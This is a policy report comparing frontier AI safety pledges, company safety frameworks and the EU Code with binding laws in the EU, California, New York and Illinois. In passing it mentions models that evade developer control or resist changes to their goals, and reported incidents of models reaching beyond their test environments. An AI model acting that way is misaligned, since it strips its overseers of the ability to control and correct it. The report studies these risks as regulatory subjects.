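# Safety commitments for the most capable AI models: what developers accept under voluntary codes and how this compares with binding law

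## The codes and laws, who is bound by them and which models they cover

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Since 2023 the companies that build frontier models have publicly promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to protect their weights (the trained numbers that make up a model; whoever copies them has the model) and, in extreme cases, not to release the models. No law required most of these promises. In the same years the European Union and several US states passed laws that cover much the same subjects and many of the same companies.

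A single model may therefore be covered by a pledge its company made in Washington, a code the company signed in Brussels, a policy on the company's own website and a California statute. These texts overlap a good deal, but they differ in who wrote them, which models they cover and whether anyone can enforce them. EU documents call the company that builds a model and puts it on the market a "provider", while US documents call it a "developer".

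### The voluntary codes

A voluntary code is a set of rules that applies only to companies that accept it. The voluntary rules for frontier models are pledges to governments, safety frameworks that each company writes for itself, and one code that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with a statute.

The oldest of the pledges dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments they had negotiated with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments that concerned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so read literally they did not apply to any model already on sale.

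The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies accepted them at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the four new companies, which brought the total to twenty, as Nvidia, the US start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

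The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence"). Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is not legally enforceable. Neither the Hindustan Times report nor IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, which quotes the text at length, mentions a compute or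 revenue threshold for deciding which models the accord covers. On 3 December the White House met the six companies and agreed dates for the first steps, the last of which is 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The United States also has a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on it. The government had not published the framework by 9 September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to President Trump, objecting to the confidentiality of the process and urging him to release the text. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the framework is being followed, and it plays little part in any comparison of wording.

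Two further codes are less prominent in Western debate. The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023, with eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It has no list of signatories, but organisations can choose to report on their conduct to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, accepted a set of AI Safety Commitments through an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The think tank Carnegie has analysed how these mirror the Seoul commitments. The similarity is some evidence that the Seoul vocabulary has spread, but not evidence of how the companies behave.

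A safety framework is a company's own document on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both appeared in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, in which every signatory promised to publish such a document. By early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed eleven frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Each company writes and interprets its own framework and can revise it. The frameworks are of legal interest because the EU Code later built its first commitment around them and California's statute requires large developers to publish one.

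The EU Code is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate means for providers to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

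| Instrument | Date | Author | Companies | Models covered | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Biden White House, with the companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; then Apple | Generative models more powerful than the mid-2023 frontier | Voluntary pledge |
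| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Each company | One company per framework | As the company defines them | Company policy |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments | No signatory list; voluntary reports to the OECD | "Most advanced AI systems" | Voluntary guidance |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI; from February 2025 also 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced | Voluntary pledge |
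| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China | Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | The signatories' own AI models | Voluntary industry pledge |
| EU Code (Safety and Security chapter) | July 2025 | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow; also Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Writer, Pleias, Linagora, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta; xAI for this chapter only | General-purpose models with systemic risk under the AI Act | Voluntary; a recognised way to show compliance with the Act |
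| White House accord | September 2026 | Trump White House, with the companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Frontier models, in training and in use | Voluntary; not enforceable |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row of this table that lists signatories, except the Chinese one. Meta accepted the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, but it was not on the Commission's list of EU Code signatories as of September 2026. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code, so it will have to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU code but did not join the 2026 accord.

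The number of signatories can also overstate how many companies the safety commitments affect. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, but it describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The chapter covers none of the models of a signatory that builds only small or specialised ones.

### How the Seoul commitments are built

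AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has a preamble and eight numbered commitments, grouped under three "outcomes". Under Outcome 1, on risk management, companies undertake to assess risks across a model's life (I), set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced (II), explain how safeguards will keep risk within those thresholds (III), set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), and keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). Under Outcome 2, on internal accountability, they undertake to assign roles and resources (VI). Under Outcome 3, on openness, they undertake to publish information about how they carry out the other commitments, within the limits of security and commercial secrecy (VII), and to explain what part,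 if any, outsiders play (VIII).

The preamble sets the document's only deadline. Signatories were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The preamble also restates the subjects of the eight White House pledges of 2023 as "current best practices", which extended them to companies such as Naver and Mistral that had not made those pledges. Signatories may change their approach later, provided they tell the public and give reasons.

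The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike a fixed numerical threshold, this definition stays current as the technology advances, but nobody outside the company can say for certain whether a model meets it. A developer a few months behind the leaders could argue in good faith that its newest model is not frontier AI and that the commitments don't apply to it.

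### How the EU Code is built

The general-purpose code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act. Safety and Security corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act uses that term for a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, such as serious harm to public health or public security.

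The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory adopts a safety framework (Commitment 1), identifies the systemic risks of its model (2), analyses each one (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It then puts in place safety (5) and security (6) mitigations, and sends a Model Report on the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers (7). The last three cover who in the company is responsible (8), reporting serious incidents (9), and further documentation and public transparency (10).

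Each commitment consists of detailed measures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Commitment 1, Measure 1.1 lists what a framework must contain, Measure 1.2 covers how the company puts it into practice, Measure 1.3 covers when the company must update it and Measure 1.4 covers what it must notify to the AI Office. Measure 1.2 also sets out the chapter's central process. Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies risks, analyses them and judges whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. Between these full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing.

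The EU code is much more precise than the Seoul commitments. Seoul signatories had nine months to publish a framework, with no fixed deadlines after that. Under Measure 1.1 of the EU code, a signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before that model goes on the market. Each update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

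Under the chapter's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, small companies may need simpler ways to comply, and a provider that can show equal or better safety by more efficient means deserves recognition. So the Code fixes the procedure quite tightly but leaves providers fairly free to choose their technical methods.

### How experts drafted the EU Code

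The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and its AI Office ran the process. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The title page of the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists nine of the 13: Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the chapter's three working groups, and two vice-chairs for each group.

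The work took nine months. A first draft came out in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave May as the expected date for the final text, but the experts finished in July, three weeks before the legal duties began to apply.

The third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. The draft had separate commitments on risk assessment throughout a model's life, checks on whether the framework remained adequate, independent external assessors, and protection of workers from retaliation. The final text places these under other commitments. Lifecycle assessment is in Measure 1.2, checks on the framework are in Measure 1.3, the treatment of staff who raise concerns is in Measure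 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, and outside evaluation is part of the rules on testing. Moving a duty to a lower level of the document does not by itself weaken it, so finding out what a company conceded or avoided requires comparing the measures line by line.

The final chapter leaves out one part of the third draft, an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office. The appendix included advice on reviewing the Code, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). When the Code was published in July, the chairs put their recommendations in a separate statement, where they asked for a review about every two years, an emergency procedure for rare cases and an AI safety unit of 100 staff. The statement places no obligations on signatories or the Commission. The third draft, released in March, had already dropped numerical performance indicators,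 with none expected in the final version.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. The study appeared on 11 July 2025, one day after the final text, but it used the earlier draft, so its numbering does not match the Code that companies signed.

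### The binding laws and their coverage tests

A statute needs a test that a court or regulator can apply, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For the common type of language model a simple approximation gives the total:

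C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as the figure Meta reported.

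The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. Meta's model falls between the two, at nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the states'.

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate a model below that | None | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026, and from 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 |
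| California, SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million a year, affiliates included, for the full set of duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 |

The European figure only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider above the threshold may argue that its model does not qualify. The chairs of the EU Code saw the threshold as a growing problem. They had drafted the Code on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within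 a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add capability tests, or make it quick for providers to contest the presumption.

The Commission already appears to be scrutinising more companies than the chairs assumed. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from October, says the Commission is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. The Commission has not named them, and a request for information does not prove that a company has committed a breach or that its model carries systemic risk. The same report notes that these duties still apply to systemic-risk models released under an open licence.

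Under California's law, a company that meets the compute test is a frontier developer and has a short list of duties. If it also meets the revenue test, it is a large frontier developer and must also publish and follow a safety framework. A small laboratory that trains one very large model therefore avoids the heavier duties, whereas the EU test does not depend on revenue. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a test based on spending on compute, but later amendments brought the test close to California's. Illinois has its own frontier statute, SB 315, and its test is not necessarily the same.

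The EU rules cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under any interpretation, because the chairs gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. xAI in effect accepted that it is covered too by signing a chapter that applies only to developers under those rules. Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not affect its position under the Act. Its 2024 model, mentioned above, had already passed the compute threshold, although a model of that age has until August 2027 to comply.

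The same five companies are almost certainly large frontier developers under the Californian and New York tests. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic now each have revenue well above $500 million, and xAI's total includes SpaceX's revenue because California counts affiliates. Compute is less certain because developers seldom publish the figure for their newest models, so the conclusion depends on the reasonable assumption that a leading model of 2026 took more than 10^26 operations to train.

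The United States has no federal counterpart, so the state tests are still the ones that count for American developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let state laws stand where they protect more than the federal text. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast also reports. The main attempts to limit state AI laws in the year to November 2026 were an executive order, a White House legislative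 framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

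## Which dangers the commitments cover

Under the Seoul commitments, each company must set thresholds for severe risks but can largely choose which risks to cover. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess and adds a procedure for finding others. The US state laws define the dangers they cover by the number of victims, the amount of damage and what the model did to cause the harm.

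### How a signatory of the EU Code identifies risks

Measure 2.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, which the European Commission publishes, names four "specified systemic risks" that a signatory must always include:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, which a model might enable by making weapons easier for newcomers to build or by making them more destructive
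- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model makes easier or more damaging, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers

A signatory has to analyse each of these risks before it can conclude that its model is harmless in that respect.

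The rest of Measure 2.1 requires signatories to look for further risks. They start by listing risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples they must draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They must also consider past incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

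Next, the company analyses the nature and possible sources of each risk on its list. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics, taken from the AI Act: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the businesses that build on the model and their users. Six other characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but are not essential. The appendix lists three kinds of possible source: 14 capabilities, such as automating AI research; ten propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as resisting changes to the model's goals; and 13 circumstances of a model's release and use, such as the number of users or how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails. The company then decides which of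 the listed risks are systemic risks of its model.

Suppose a company considers the harm a chatbot may do to the mental health of people who depend on it. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, and the harm grows with the number of users, which is one of the six supporting characteristics. But an older, weaker model might do the same harm, so the company could conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and drop it. The recitals call for good faith when the meaning of the appendix is in doubt, and the AI Office could question the company's reasoning. Even so, the open search depends far more on the company's own judgement than the four fixed risks do.

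Under Measure 2.2, the company then writes scenarios describing how each risk it has identified might become real. A scenario for cyber offence might involve a small criminal group that uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software and locks the records of many hospitals at once. The scenarios give later tests something definite to measure. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate".

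Testing can also reveal risks. Under Measure 3.2 of the Code, model evaluations should include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

### The risks in companies' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats in twelve company frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven covered biological weapons in some form and ten covered cyberattacks. Only two, from Google DeepMind and Nvidia, listed manipulation. Discrimination appeared only in the frameworks of Nvidia and Cohere, which focus less on catastrophes than the others.

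The table below compares the EU Code and the 2026 accord with the frameworks of six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents: a voluntary policy and a framework for legal compliance. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta follow METR's list.

| Document | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation |
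|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but "exploratory" |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
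| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2026 accord | Yes | Not named | Yes | In part | Not named |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It sets none for cyberattacks, which Anthropic treated in 2025 as an emerging category under evaluation. Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. When it announced its compliance framework for California's law in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic's current list for that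 framework adds harmful manipulation, probably because of the EU Code, since California's law does not cover manipulation.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category for persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped that category and tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures such as its rules on how models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

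OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, nevertheless lists all four of the Code's risks. It defines cyber offence and CBRN in almost the same words as the Code. It sets out risk tiers (levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards) for every risk except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach still exploratory. The company believes monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before release. However, the Code requires signatories to analyse each specified risk, including with model evaluations, so the AI Office will have to decide whether monitoring is enough. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary for EU purposes, and the full version sent to the AI Office may contain more.

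The 2026 accord has a shorter list. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. The word "including" allows for other risks but does not oblige signatories to consider any particular one. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

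### What counts as systemic or catastrophic in law

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three essential characteristics, which the Code adopts, but gives no figures. One characteristic is an impact on the EU market, which may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

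California's law takes a different approach. Under the definition in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

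- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, in either case without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

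The definition covers cyberattacks carried out "without meaningful human oversight", so an attack in which criminals direct a model step by step may fall outside it, however much damage it does. For CBRN weapons, expert-level help from a model is enough to meet the definition. The EU Code treats help to human attackers as a risk in both fields.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended Act replaced this with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the threshold for victims to more than 50 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the term in nearly the same words as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final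 version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has adopted a virtually identical definition and the same compute and revenue tests in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Companies don't always use these definitions in their own policies. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it refers to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the state laws but would be far less severe than that. OpenAI's compliance framework uses figures close to California's, but refers to more than 50 deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries.

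### Two cases under each definition

Suppose a political group uses a model to send millions of voters false messages, each tailored to its recipient, before an election. In a second case, a model carries out a cyberattack that causes $200 million in damage. Nobody is injured in either case.

| Definition | Minimum harm | Election manipulation | $200 million cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | Yes, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | Probably, on the same condition |
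| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act as first passed, critical harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act as amended and Illinois SB 315, catastrophic risk | As in California | No | No |

The election campaign falls outside the California and New York definitions because it causes less than the minimum harm and because manipulation is not among the kinds of model conduct they list. Even if the messages set off a riot that killed 60 people, the campaign would probably still not qualify. Both states do list theft by false pretence, so a model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident, with no meaningful human oversight, could qualify. Under the EU Code, voter manipulation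 is a specified risk, and signatories must assess it whether or not anyone is likely to be hurt.

The $200 million cyberattack does a fifth of the damage that the state laws require. Five such attacks would total $1 billion but would count only if they formed a single incident. One attack could count if it hit hospitals and seriously injured more than 50 patients, provided the model acted without meaningful oversight. The state definitions also concern foreseeable risk, so a developer that learned of the attack would have reason to ask whether the same model could cause a much larger one. The Code would require the developer to assess cyber offence before any attack took place.

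### A short list or a broad one

OpenAI's criteria for its voluntary framework illustrate why a developer might cover only a short list of dangers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A company that applies these criteria can say in advance which test result would worry it, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. It can also spend its testing budget on the dangers that could kill the most people. A long list may lead to many pages of analysis but few useful tests.

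The removal of persuasion shows a possible drawback of this approach. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about OpenAI's revision, with some praising its clearer categories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a topic for research under the framework. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. His objection is convincing on measurement. OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion strong enough to move almost anyone, and Google DeepMind includes manipulation in a framework built around capability levels. If companies track only what they can already measure well, they have less reason to develop better measurements.

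The argument for a broad list is that some harms build up slowly across many people. Damage to mental health or fundamental rights may never involve a single incident, so the state definitions would miss it however large it became. The Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data is still poor. But gradual harms are hard to trace to one model, and a company can meet the duty to consider them with a few paragraphs explaining why they are not systemic. The case for giving manipulation a fixed place on the list is stronger, because testers can at least compare how well different models persuade people.

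The Code gives concentration of power as an example of a danger to consider, but none of the company frameworks in the table has a category for it. Anthropic's policy comes closest with its threshold for automated research, which it justifies partly by the danger of rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. That threshold measures how much AI speeds up research and doesn't address who gains power.

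## Risk thresholds and the promise not to proceed

The most demanding promise in any of the codes is not to build or release a model whose risk the company cannot bring below a threshold. The company sets this threshold at the level of risk it will not accept. The White House commitments of 2023 had no such clause, and press accounts of the 2026 accord mention none. The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and most companies' own frameworks do contain one, but the strength of the wording varies widely.

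### The Seoul wording

Under paragraph II of the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, signatories set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close their models come to reaching them. Under paragraph IV, they continue to develop or deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, and they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below them.

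The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent does not exceed them if the company judges that its filters reliably block such requests. The duty to stop, which covers training as well as release, arises only if the company concludes that no available safeguard is good enough.

Signatories should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which people use the model. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should assess this. It also sets no minimum standard, so a company with very high thresholds could keep the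 promise for years without facing a hard decision.

### Tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU Code turns the same idea into a procedure. Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, although a signatory may add other measures, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so a signatory whose model passes its highest tier has to define a new one.

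Under Measure 4.1, a signatory may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but it must use tiers for the four specified risks, which include manipulation. OpenAI's public compliance framework has no tiers for manipulation, so it falls short of the measure unless the full version sent to the AI Office adds them.

Under Measure 1.1, the company's framework must also outline the safeguards each tier calls for. It must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

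The signatory must describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, since reaching a tier does not settle this by itself. It must also justify why this method keeps each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. The Code does not set a numerical limit for "acceptable", such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate probability and severity, but they may use a verbal score such as "moderate".

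The company must also build in a safety margin that allows for the possibilities that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, and that users find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and leaves its size to the company.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must first hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and repeat the full assessment before going further. The measure does not require a company to abandon a model permanently.

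The developer sets the tiers, chooses the margin and decides whether to proceed. The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that a regulator, the AI Office, sees the reasoning. It receives the unredacted framework and a Model Report that justifies the decision to proceed, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company tests whether its model can break into simulated corporate networks, and it sets a tier at 60% of the tasks. The model completes 50%. The company adds 5 percentage points because its testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability (weak elicitation), and 8 points for gains after the test, for instance from better software tools around the model:

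50 + 5 + 8 = 63

The company treats the tier as reached because 63 is more than 60, although the model scored well below 60. With a margin of 13 points, any score of 47 or higher has the same result.

The company now needs the tier's safeguards. Suppose its criterion allows at most 100 of every 1,000 serious attempts at misuse to succeed. In tests its filters stop 95% of attempts, so 50 get through. But attackers will probably find new tricks, so the company assumes the filters will stop only 85% in practice. That lets 150 through, so the risk is not acceptable. Under Measure 4.2 the company has to improve the filters or limit who can use the model, and then assess it again.

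Another company could test the same model, allow only 3 and 5 points, arrive at 58 and conclude that the model has not reached the tier. A third could set the tier at 70%. Each would have to justify its figures to the AI Office, but neither would automatically break the Code.

Real margins are harder to calculate than this addition suggests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and the point of danger. In October 2024, the company replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic did not consider the science of evaluations mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently.

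### How companies word the promise

In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company frameworks it studied. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The table gives the wording of five companies, including Anthropic's policy before and after its February 2026 rewrite.

| Framework | Trigger | What the company promises |
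|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" capability | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Critical" capability | Sufficient safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release |
| Meta | "Critical" risk that it cannot mitigate | To stop development and apply a list of measures |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | Appropriate safeguards, with a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development |
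| xAI | Numerical thresholds that it "may utilize" | A condition for halting deployment but none for halting development |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | A capability threshold | No deployment until the required safeguards are in place |
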